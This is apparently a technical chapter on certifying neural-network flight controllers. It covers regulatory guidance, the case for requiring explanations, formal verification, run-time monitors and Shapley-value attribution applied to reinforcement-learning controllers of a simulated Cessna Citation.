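The guidance has changed faster than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise remotely or be absent. Comments were due by 12 August. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, and asked there for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

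The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches from the viewpoint of the manufacturers they work for. By their account, the FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and restricts the first approvals to the learned kind. The roadmap does not yet set detailed certification rules.

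One FAA project involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance, using evidence about the network's design, training data and test performance. The function is only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, unlike with a controller that moves an elevator a hundred times a second.

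SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, published as ARP6983 and ED-324, that is meant to bring the two sides together. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first version will cover only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

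Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA worries the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The agency wants evidence of measurable characteristics, including the expected error, the sensitivity of the output to small input changes, and behavior outside the intended operating range. An applicant could measure all of these without explaining how the network works.

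The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) takes a similar view on adaptation. It recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft systems remain fixed after training.

### The argument for refusing certification

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation. It means systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. With the international pilots' federation IFALPA, it also asked for transparent and explainable systems in ECA and IFALPA's *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). The argument behind this view can be set out as follows:

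1. An authority should certify a safety-critical controller only if it has good assurance that the controller will behave acceptably in all its approved conditions.
2. Good assurance requires an explanation of how the controller produces its commands.
3. Nobody can give such an explanation for a neural-network actor.
4. Therefore no authority should certify a neural-network actor.

Few people in aviation dispute the first premise. The third is too sweeping, because an engineer can plot everything the two-input altitude actor does, and van Zijl's small IDHP actor behaved almost linearly on one flight. But it is fair for an attitude actor with 5,000 weights, at least until someone produces an explanation and shows that it is faithful.

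That leaves the second premise. The best case for it is that testing can't carry the burden alone. Engineers usually take the requirement for catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes to mean at most about one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $p$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is about $e^{-pn}$. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than $p$, a tester needs

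$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{3}{p} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

without a single failure. That is more than 340,000 years of flying. A simulator can run faster than real time, but those hours count only as far as the simulator matches the aircraft.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, so its developers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and check that their tests have exercised all of the code. Neither method works well for a neural network. Its weights don't correspond to individual requirements, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. An explanation could provide some of the missing evidence by showing why the results on tested states should extend to untested ones.

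Aviation already trusts pilots, whose inner workings nobody can trace, and examiners license them on training, medical checks and observed performance. Supporters of learned controllers can reasonably cite this precedent, but the comparison is imperfect because examiners have long experience of how people fail, and a candidate can answer questions about a decision. A network may also fail in ways that no human pilot would, such as the ACAS Xu reversal when an angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees.

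The regulators don't treat the second premise as absolute. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap requires that humans can understand AI decisions *or* oversee them. EASA's Issue 2 has a component for managing the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "black box". Bezzecchi and colleagues mention formal methods and run-time monitors among the techniques that EASA may come to accept as evidence. These are the two serious alternatives to explanation, and they provide different kinds of assurance.

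### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given range. A toy controller is enough to show how. It has one input, a pitch-rate error $e$ between −1 and 1, and two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,e+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,e), \qquad u = h_1 - h_2$$

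Suppose the command $u$ must never exceed 1 degree. A quick way to check this is to propagate the whole range of inputs through the network. The first neuron, $h_1$, lies between 0 and 2 and the second, $h_2$, between 0 and 1, so $u$ must lie between −1 and 2. This doesn't show whether $u$ can exceed 1, because the upper bound of 2 combines the highest value of $h_1$ with the lowest value of $h_2$, and no single error produces both.

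The verifier therefore splits the problem at the point where the second neuron switches on. For $e \le 0$ that neuron is off, and $u = e + 1$, which is at most 1. For $e \ge 0$ it is on, and $u = (e+1) - e = 1$. The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for every error in the range, including those that nobody tested.

Each ACAS Xu network is hard to verify because its 300 ReLU neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, more than $10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the problem manageable in *Reluplex* (2017) by considering a neuron's on and off cases separately only when the proof required it. They proved, for instance, that 42 of the 45 networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing within a specified range of distances. Their tool also found inputs that violated some other properties. Decision trees are easier to verify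 because each path through a tree is already a separate case.

The Delft IDHP actors use tanh neurons, whose curves have no switching point. A verifier can enclose each curve between straight lines, but for one useful property even that is unnecessary. The actor's response to the pitch-rate error $e$ is a sum of ten products $v_j w_{je}$, each multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. Whatever the state, the response must therefore satisfy

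$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min(0,\,v_j w_{je}) \;\le\; \frac{\partial z}{\partial e} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(0,\,v_j w_{je})$$

If all ten products have the same sign, a larger error always moves the command in the same direction, provided the other inputs stay fixed. In flight, the error and the pitch rate change together, but the same calculation works if the two weights into each neuron are combined. It needs so little arithmetic that a computer could repeat it after every weight update. So some proofs can be redone as a controller learns in flight, although this one covers only the direction of a response and doesn't show whether the aircraft is stable.

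Proving a property of the closed loop also requires a model of the aircraft. One approach starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every command the actor could give in those states, and then computes a set that contains every state that could follow. It repeats this for as many steps as the requirement covers. Each computed set is slightly too large and the excess builds up, so after many steps the proof may fail for a safe controller.

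Another approach avoids following the flight step by step. It looks for a function $L(s)$, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step under the actor's commands:

$$L\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) < L(s)$$

Here $f$ is the model that gives the next state, and $L$ works like height in a bowl. If $L$ falls at every step, the state can't climb over the rim, and under mild conditions it settles at the bottom. The verifier has to prove the inequality for every state inside the rim except the target. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues trained neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions and then proved the inequality. Their examples included an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They also handled cases in which a second network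 had to estimate the state from incomplete measurements. These proofs cover the closed loop, but the machines are much simpler than a business jet with ice on its wings.

It is tempting to use the critic as the Lyapunov function, since it already scores every state. If all rewards are penalties, the expected cost $J = -V$ is positive away from the target. In a deterministic system with a penalty of $c_t$ at each step, $J(s_t) = c_t + \gamma J(s_{t+1})$, so the cost falls from one step to the next only if

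$$c_t > (1-\gamma)\,J(s_t)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the next penalty has to exceed 1 percent of the total expected cost. Training doesn't guarantee this, even for a perfect critic. An IDHP critic outputs only the slopes of $J$, not $J$ itself. A critic may be a good first guess for $L$, but it still needs a separate proof.

If its assumptions hold, a proof gives certainty about states that no one has examined, which no explanation can do. But it covers only the stated property, for the assumed aircraft model and sensors. The proofs about ACAS Xu, for instance, did not rule out near collisions. A proof of stability for the undamaged Citation would not apply to one with a jammed rudder unless the model included that failure.

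### Watching the controller in flight

A run-time monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second and, when it gets too close to a limit, changes the actor's command or hands control to a trusted backup. It does not prove that the actor is safe. The F-16 has carried a system of this kind since 2014 to stop its human pilots from flying into the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has not done so in time.

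The hard part is deciding when to step in. Take an aircraft that must stay above a minimum altitude. It is descending at a speed $w$, the backup needs $\tau$ seconds to react, and it can then pull up with a vertical acceleration $b$. The altitude it will lose is

$$d = w\tau + \frac{w^2}{2b}$$

If the aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second, it loses 60 metres of height during a one-second delay and a recovery with an upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The monitor therefore has to act at least 60 metres above the floor. It doesn't need access to the actor's weights, so it works equally well for a frozen network, an IDHP controller that changes 50 times a second or a human.

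The monitor still depends on an accurate estimate of what the aircraft can do. If ice halves the available acceleration, the same recovery takes 100 metres, and a monitor set for 60 will act too late. The designers can allow a larger margin, but then the monitor interrupts more safe flights. This is a particular problem for adaptive control, which is valued mainly for coping with unforeseen changes, because the designers base the monitor's margins on the changes they expect.

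Some monitors intervene more gently. They pick the command closest to the actor's that keeps a safety margin $m(s)$ from shrinking too fast:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\,\big(a-\pi(s_t)\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,m(s_t)$$

The constant $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, so the margin can lose at most that fraction in each step and never falls below zero. The guarantee holds only if the model predicts the next state correctly and some allowed command always exists. With an online learner, the algorithm that identifies the aircraft must receive the command the monitor actually sent. If it receives the actor's original command instead, its estimate of how strongly the elevator acts will be wrong, and every later update will use that estimate.

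In conventional designs, an independent monitor can help justify developing the monitored part to a lower assurance level. This would help a neural actor a great deal, but EASA's Issue 2 rules out such reductions for items inside a machine-learning component. The June 2026 draft may be more open to them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace the human monitor in highly automated operations. It also describes a possible one-level reduction for systems that make flying safer overall, though never for catastrophic failure conditions.

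A monitor also does not detect poor flying within its limits. If it allowed 30 degrees of bank, it would not react to the 15-degree roll error in the jammed-rudder case while the requested bank was small. It cannot detect that the controller is wasting fuel, wearing out the control surfaces or confusing the pilot unless someone has written a limit for each. The pilot still needs to know why control is transferred when that happens.

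### Missing requirements and unexplained failures

Proof and monitoring both check a controller against a list of requirements that someone has to write. Opponents of unexplained controllers can argue that an explanation helps because it may reveal behavior nobody thought to prohibit. If an analysis showed that an actor relied heavily on altitude to set the rudder, for example, an engineer would want to know why, even if the controller met every written requirement.

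Readable controllers have missing requirements too, and testing can expose them. Realistic simulation revealed the weakness of Neumark's PID tuning, and real flights revealed the gap in the interceptor's training. Explanation is one way to look for gaps in the requirements, but there is little reason to think it finds them better than a varied set of tests.

The advantage of an explanation is clearer once something has gone wrong. A monitor's log would show when the aircraft approached a limit, and a verifier can produce an exact input that breaks a requirement, but neither gives the reason. Bak and Tran's search found the encounter in which ACAS Xu reversed its turn, but they had to inspect the encounter to notice the jump in angle. That observation suggests a repair. Without it, the designers could only add the encounter to the training data and hope that the system's behavior in similar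 encounters would also improve.

Two Citation flight trials failed with inverted model parameters. A monitor could have ended them safely, but a proof that assumed correct parameters would not have applied. The team could identify the inversion because each parameter had a physical meaning. Finding a similar error would have been much harder for an investigator who had only the weights of a large neural actor.

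The second premise is therefore too strong. An authority can have good assurance that a controller respects a particular limit without knowing how it chooses its commands, if a proof or a monitor covers that limit and its assumptions hold. But this doesn't assure the authority that the limits are the right ones, or that the manufacturer will be able to repair the controller after an accident. A reasonable rule would require proof or monitoring wherever engineers can state the danger precisely, and explanations good enough to diagnose the failures that remain. For a flight controller, the designer and the investigator would then have the strongest claim to an explanation of the network itself. The pilot needs reliable information about what the aircraft can still do, much of which the monitor can supply.

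## Dividing a command among its inputs

An investigator who has the actor's weights and the recorded measurements can recompute any command, but the result doesn't show how much each measurement contributed. Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs. For example, it might attribute 3 degrees of a 4-degree elevator command to the pitch-rate error and 1 degree to the airspeed. Most flight-control studies make this division with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory.

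### Shares that add up

Take a gain-scheduled controller with two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is the pitch-rate error in degrees per second. The second, $x_2$, measures how far the airspeed is below a reference speed, on a scale where the gain doubles at $x_2 = 1$. The elevator command in degrees is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2$$

The command is 4 degrees when the error is 2 and $x_2 = 1$, and 0 at the baseline, where there is no error and the airspeed is at its reference. The low airspeed's share of the 4 degrees depends on which input changes first. If the error changes first, it raises the command from 0 to 2, and the low airspeed then adds another 2. If the airspeed changes first, it adds nothing because there is no error to multiply, and the error then adds all 4.

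In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders. The error's contribution is then $(2+4)/2 = 3$ and the airspeed's is $(2+0)/2 = 1$, which add up to 4. For $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $C$ is a subset called a coalition, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the inputs in $C$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$. In the example, $v$ is 0 for no inputs, 2 for the error alone, 0 for the airspeed alone and 4 for both.

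Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the contributions add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.
- *Linearity*: if a command is the sum of two controllers' outputs, an input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition get equal contributions. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, any two of them can pass a law, so each gets a third of the credit.
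- *Nullity*: an input that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all inputs satisfies all three but gives credit to inputs that the controller ignores.

### The background set

The formula needs the controller's output when some inputs are unknown, but an actor can't run with inputs missing, so the method has to fill in replacement values. The example took them from a single baseline state. More often, the method takes them from a background set, which is a sample of states, and averages the resulting outputs.

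Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of a model's output, along with several ways to estimate them. For a linear controller the result is simple. Setting input $i$ to its actual value changes the average output by the same amount whichever inputs are already known, so

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \bar{x}_i\big)$$

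where $w_i$ is the gain and $\bar{x}_i$ is the input's average over the background set. The contributions add up to the command minus the average command. (Lundberg and Lee print the controller's constant term as the starting value, but the sum only works in general if the starting value is the average output.)

Neumark's conventional controller has a gain of 1.8, so an error of 2 produces a command of 3.6 degrees, ignoring the small derivative term. If the background states come from steady flight with an average error of 0, the error contributes all 3.6 degrees. If they come from a manoeuvre with an average error of 2, it contributes nothing. The controller and the command are the same in both cases, so the reader needs to know the background set to interpret a contribution.

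In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering applied SHAP to a DDPG actor that drives a simulated car. They took the background data from a test drive, because randomly generated inputs could include combinations the actor had never trained on. The average action was 0.08 on a scale from −1 (hardest braking) to 1 (full acceleration). At one point on the route, the action was 1.0 and the current speed limit contributed 1.45, so the other six inputs together must have contributed about −0.53. They concluded that the car was accelerating fully mainly because the speed limit was high. More exactly, the limit was high compared with the rest of that test drive.

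Replacing inputs separately can also create unrealistic combinations when the inputs normally move together. Suppose Neumark's controller receives the requested and the actual pitch rate as two inputs, both now 2 degrees per second and both 0 on average. The command is $1.8 \times 2 - 1.8 \times 2 = 0$. The linear formula gives the request a contribution of 3.6 degrees and the actual rate −3.6. Computing these contributions requires combining a request of 2 with an actual rate of 0, which may never happen when the aircraft tracks requests well.

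The alternative is to draw the unknown inputs only from states that match the known ones. If the aircraft always tracks perfectly, a request of 2 implies an actual rate of 2, so the expected command is 0 for every coalition and both contributions are 0. Researchers call this the conditional approach. The marginal approach draws the unknown inputs regardless of the known ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the marginal or the conditional approach. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal one. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional one, because they think a policy's output in an impossible state can't be interpreted. One advantage of the marginal values for a controller, 3.6 and −3.6, is that they describe how it would respond to the actual and requested rates when the two differ, which can easily happen if a surface jams. The conditional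 values, which are zero, describe only the flights in the sample. The SHAP software uses the marginal approach, so most published results for controllers do too.

### KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepSHAP and gradients

An actor with nine inputs has $2^9 = 512$ coalitions. With 100 background states, an exact calculation takes about 51,000 runs of the network for each command. A laptop can do this in about a second if the network has 5,000 weights. With 36 inputs there are 69 billion coalitions, so an exact calculation is impractical.

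KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, evaluates a sample of the coalitions and fits a linear model to the results. The model has one coefficient per input, and the coefficients are the estimated contributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit recovers the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

$$\pi(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so in practice the contributions must add up exactly. In the two-input example, the two remaining coalitions have equal weights. The fit therefore minimises $(2-\phi_1)^2 + (0-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2 = 4$, which again gives $\phi_1 = 3$ and $\phi_2 = 1$. With nine inputs, a coalition of one has 35 times the weight of a coalition of four, because very small and very large coalitions are the most informative about single inputs. KernelSHAP needs only the network's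 inputs and outputs, but it is slow. Running the network usually takes longer than solving the regression, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024).

LIME, an older method, also fits a linear model around one input, but its users choose the weights by rule of thumb. The starting value and contributions may therefore not add up to the command. If all four coalitions in the example have equal weight and the sum is unconstrained, the fit still gives contributions of 3 and 1, but its starting value is −0.5, so it predicts a command of 3.5 degrees instead of 4.

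Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's intuitions. In one story, three men score 5, 4 and 0 points, and the group earns a dollar for each point of its highest score. Shapley values give them 3 dollars, 2 dollars and nothing. In both this story and one about symptoms, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This is some evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit, but it doesn't show that the values help anyone understand a controller.

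DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's weights. It builds on a method called DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's output with its output in a reference state. For the small IDHP actor with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the contribution of input $i$ before the final limiting step is

$$\phi_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,w_{ji}\,(x_i - r_i)\;\frac{\tanh(h_j)-\tanh(h_j^r)}{h_j - h_j^r}$$

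Here $r$ is the reference state and $h_j^r$ is the value that neuron $j$ receives in it. The fraction is the neuron's average slope between the reference and the present state. The contributions of all the inputs add up to exactly the difference between the two outputs. Each individual contribution is approximate, because DeepSHAP divides each neuron's change in proportion to what each input sends it, without considering the different orders. DeepSHAP needs one backward pass through the network per background state, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes, so 100 passes replace 51,000 runs.

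Plain gradients are faster still to compute. A gradient is the change in the command per unit of a small change in one input. In the example, both gradients at $(2, 1)$ are 2, although the Shapley values are 3 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 4 and 2, which add up to 6 degrees, more than the 4-degree command. Gradients describe how the command would change if the error or the airspeed changed slightly, which is useful for judging stability but doesn't account for the present 4 degrees.

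Gradients are least informative when a controller reaches its limits. He, Nabil and Song (2020) trained a TD3 controller for a quadrotor, and their paper, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the curve is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is 0. Similarly, when an actor commands full elevator, its gradients are close to zero for every input, just when an investigator would most want to know what drove the command. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the present state. In the paper's example, the average is one half, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives the correct total of 1. The method typically takes about 50 gradient calculations.

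The table gives the cost of explaining one command from an actor with nine inputs, using 100 background states where the method needs them.

| Method | Needs the weights | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | No | Unknown inputs vary independently of known ones | About 51,000 network runs, or fewer with sampling |
| DeepSHAP | Yes | The same, and proportional sharing within each neuron | 100 backward passes |
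| LIME | No | A linear model with hand-picked weights fits near the state | One network run per sampled combination |
| Plain gradient | Yes | Small changes are the ones that matter | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | One baseline and one path to it are representative | About 50 backward passes |

For a small flight controller, computing time is rarely a reason to choose an approximation. It matters more for actors that take camera images, or for explanations that must be computed during flight.

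### Action, value and performance

An engineer can apply any of these methods to the critic as easily as to the actor, but the results mean different things. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) distinguished behavior, predictions and outcomes, which they called action, value and performance. SHAP explains the action when applied to an actor, and the prediction, including any error the critic makes, when applied to a critic. Neither explanation shows how much an input helps the agent perform well.

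In one example, an agent on a grid of squares moves north twice to reach the goal. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from the first row and 9 from the second. The inputs are the agent's column and row. With neither known, the expected value is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the first row lowers it to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row contributes −0.5 to the predicted value. But the agent moves north in every square, so the row contributes nothing to the action. Hiding the row would not change what the agent does, so it contributes nothing to performance either.

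An input can also affect the action without affecting performance, as the road sign does at the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' self-driving-car example. At the second junction, the sign does affect performance, because a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Without the sign, the car would choose correctly there half the time, and its expected return would fall from 9 to 4. The sign's direction and distance share the 5-point difference equally.

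| Input | Action chosen | Value predicted | Performance achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, in the grid's first row | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sign's direction, first junction | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Sign's direction, second junction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The figures for the action are contributions to the probability of the turn the car takes, so they are not in the same units as the other two columns. They also depend on using the conditional approach. The car follows only the arrow, but on its route a sign showing 10 miles always points right, so the distance alone identifies the turn and also gets 0.25. The marginal approach would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance nothing.

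To measure performance, someone has to let the agent act with inputs missing. For each coalition, the agent receives only the known inputs whenever it is in the state under study, and all its inputs elsewhere:

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_t \mid s_t = s,\ \text{only the inputs in } C \text{ known in state } s\,\big]$$

When inputs are missing, the agent acts as it does on average across the states that match the inputs it can observe. An input's contribution can therefore be negative. In another of the 2023 grids, the best move is east in one square and north in all the others. In the square next to the exception, knowing only the row makes the wrong move, east, more likely, so the row lowers performance there.

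This definition works well for board games but less well for an aircraft. A flight controller rarely returns to exactly the same state, so hiding the angle of attack in one state means hiding it for a hundredth of a second. The next command would correct most of the resulting error, so nearly every input would seem unimportant. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version that hides an input in every state. In the grid just described, the column contributes 1.43 to performance and the row 0.64. For a controller, the global version comes closer to measuring the effect of a failed sensor, which a certifier would want to know.

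Even then, a low contribution doesn't mean an input is physically unimportant. *BXRL* (2026) points out that an input can be central to how the environment behaves and still have a contribution of zero if it doesn't affect which decision is best. If the best elevator command were the same at every fuel load, hiding the fuel load wouldn't worsen control, however much it changed the aircraft's motion.

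Interpreting the numbers is a separate step, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for them. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained why one coordinate mattered more than the other in a taxi game. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two numbers. They now recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses and testing them.

### Learning to estimate the explanations

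Of the three, performance takes by far the most computation to explain. An actor with nine inputs has 512 coalitions, and each requires its own simulated flights. At 100 one-minute flights per coalition, that is about 36 days of simulated flying, while Neumark's controllers were trained on less than an hour. The conditional approach adds more computation because it averages over all the states that match the known inputs for each coalition.

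Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by training networks to predict the answers. Their method, FastSVERL, extends *FastSHAP* (2021), which did this for ordinary prediction models. To explain actions, it works in two steps:

1. The first network receives a state with some inputs masked and tries to predict the probability of each action. It can't get every case right, because different states look the same once masked. The error is smallest when it predicts their average, which is exactly the $v(C)$ that the Shapley formula needs.
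2. The second network receives the full state and outputs a contribution for every input. Its training uses the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but over many states at once. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally, so that the contributions add up.

After training, the second network produces each new explanation in one run. To explain performance, FastSVERL also trains a value function that takes the state under study and the coalition as extra inputs. This single network covers all the coalitions, which would otherwise each need separate simulations.

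Beechey and Şimşek tested the method mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code and gets clues after each guess. The smallest version has 8 inputs and 53 states, so they could compute the exact values for comparison. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network they trained. Errors in the first network carried over to the second.

The largest version of the game has 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Explaining an action took about 1.2 million training updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second, almost the same as in a version with 24 inputs and 43 million states. This is good evidence that training remains feasible as the game grows, but not that the explanations stay accurate, because nobody can compute the exact values at that size. The one explanation shown in detail is sensible, since the agent's recent guesses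 had the most influence and the empty rows for future guesses had none. In separate tests on grids of different sizes, the training needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of inputs.

They also found a way to skip the first network. Each training step instead uses the action probability from one randomly chosen state that matches the known inputs. These samples are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest game, skipping the network halved the total training time and was as accurate as using the exact averages.

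In another experiment, relevant to controllers that learn in flight, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks for predicted value alongside an agent whose policy was still changing. The errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly if there were only one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. An IDHP controller that updates 50 times a second would need 500 explanation updates a second to have 10 per policy update. That looks feasible for small networks, and it would cover the periods of rapid change that van Zijl had to leave out.

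But nobody has shown that the method works on such a controller. All the agents in these experiments were deep Q-networks, which have no actor and choose from a short list of actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend to continuous actions, but consider continuous states a serious difficulty because recorded experience covers them only sparsely. The shortcut with single samples searches the record for states whose known inputs match exactly, and two measurements of pitch rate almost never match to the last decimal. An engineer would have to decide how close a match must be or train another network to generate matching states. Beechey and Şimşek also did not test whether the explanations help people.

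## What attribution found in flight controllers

Two linked studies at TU Delft used SHAP to explain IDHP controllers flying a simulated Cessna Citation. In ordinary flight, the actor was a nearly linear control law with slowly changing gains. Near the stall, the actor still looked linear, but a law recovered from one stretch of flight did not reproduce the actor's commands, even though the network's weights had barely changed. Other researchers have applied SHAP to controllers that finished training before use, whose behavior is harder to reduce to a formula.

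### One elevator command

Van Zijl explained only the actor because it alone issues the commands. He recorded its inputs and weights during each simulated flight and afterwards applied DeepSHAP to a copy of the network.

His first example comes from the longitudinal controller's initial training, in which it had to follow a pitch rate that swung between −5 and 5 degrees per second every five seconds. The weights had settled about 40 seconds into the 60-second run, so he drew 200 background states from the last 20 seconds. The table breaks down the elevator command at 57.24 seconds. The command is measured from the trim setting, the deflection that holds the aircraft in steady flight, and a negative angle raises the nose.

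| Item | Measured value | Contribution (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Average command over the last 20 seconds | | 0.184 |
| Pitch-rate error | 0.048 deg/s | +0.0461 |
| Angle of attack | 6.367 deg | −0.0623 |
| Pitch angle | 4.087 deg | +0.2835 |
| Pitch rate | 1.6525 deg/s | −0.4755 |
| Command | | −0.024 |

These numbers come from van Zijl's chart, and they add up. Some of the numbers in his text differ, including a pitch rate ten times smaller.

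The command is almost zero, but the pitch rate and the pitch angle each contribute more than ten times its size, in opposite directions. Someone watching only the elevator would miss this. The breakdown is useful because it shows how much the command depends on each sensor. If the pitch-rate sensor stuck at its average reading, the elevator would move by nearly half a degree.

### Stretches of nearly constant weights

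The main test was a mission of climbs, descents and turns, during which the controller kept learning. To apply DeepSHAP to it, van Zijl wrote an algorithm, constant weight segment detection, that finds periods in which the weights hardly moved:

1. Find the largest and smallest values that any of the actor's weights reaches during the flight. The tolerance is 5 percent of the difference.
2. Mark a border at the start of the flight, and compare the weights at each later time step with those at the latest border.
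3. As soon as any weight has moved by more than the tolerance, mark a new border there.
4. Discard segments shorter than 200 samples, or four seconds. Explain each remaining segment using the weights at its midpoint.

In symbols, with $t_b$ as the time of the latest border, a new one follows when for any weight $k$

$$\big|w_k(t) - w_k(t_b)\big| > 0.05\,\big(w_{\max} - w_{\min}\big)$$

Eight segments, covering 77 percent of the mission, passed for the longitudinal controller, and 16 segments, covering 68 percent, passed for the lateral controller. The tolerance depends on the whole record, so the algorithm can run only after the flight, and coverage is a poor measure of how steady a controller was. When van Zijl repeated the mission with a damaged aileron, lateral coverage rose to 81 percent, probably because the damage drove the weights further apart, which loosened the tolerance.

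A change in the weights doesn't always change the actor's behavior. Two neighboring longitudinal segments had different weights but almost the same control law. The lateral actor controls both the ailerons and the rudder, and the algorithm sometimes started a new segment when only the rudder's weights had changed. Van Zijl suggested checking only the weights that affect the output under study.

### The recovered control law

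Within every segment, plotting an input's value against its contribution gave a straight line. The actor has no bias terms, so it commands exactly the trim setting when all its inputs are zero. The intercepts of the lines therefore cancel out, and only the slopes matter. Averaged over the segments, they give this law for the elevator's deviation from trim:

$$\Delta\delta_e = -0.408\,q - 0.137\,\alpha + 0.054\,\theta + 0.746\,(q - q_R)$$

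Here $\alpha$ is the angle of attack and $\theta$ the pitch angle. The elevator pushes the nose down if it rises faster than requested, even though the slope on pitch rate is negative. That slope looks dangerous by itself because it means a rising nose leads to more nose-up elevator, but the pitch rate also appears in the error, and its total coefficient is $0.746 - 0.408 = 0.338$. When tracking is perfect, the error term is zero and the first term supplies the nose-up elevator that keeps the aircraft rotating against air resistance. Van Zijl interpreted the slope in much the same way.

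The rudder law is stranger because it barely depends on sideslip, even though the reward weights sideslip heavily. The actor receives the sideslip angle twice, once as a measurement and once as an error from a requested value of zero, and the two slopes add up to only −0.008. The rudder command depends mainly on roll rate and roll angle, so it acts before a turn causes sideslip. This worked well on the mission, where sideslip stayed within about 0.1 degrees. But if a failed engine produced 10 degrees of sideslip and the same law still held, the measured sideslip would at first add only 0.08 degrees of rudder. A designer would want to know this before relying on the controller to adapt to such a failure.

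Van Zijl checked the explanation by comparing the sum of the SHAP values with the network's output when its weights were frozen. The two matched, but SHAP values add up to the output by construction, so the match doesn't test the explanation. He then split the flight into 640 pieces of only 20 samples each and credited DeepSHAP's method for the match that remained, though any background set would have produced it.

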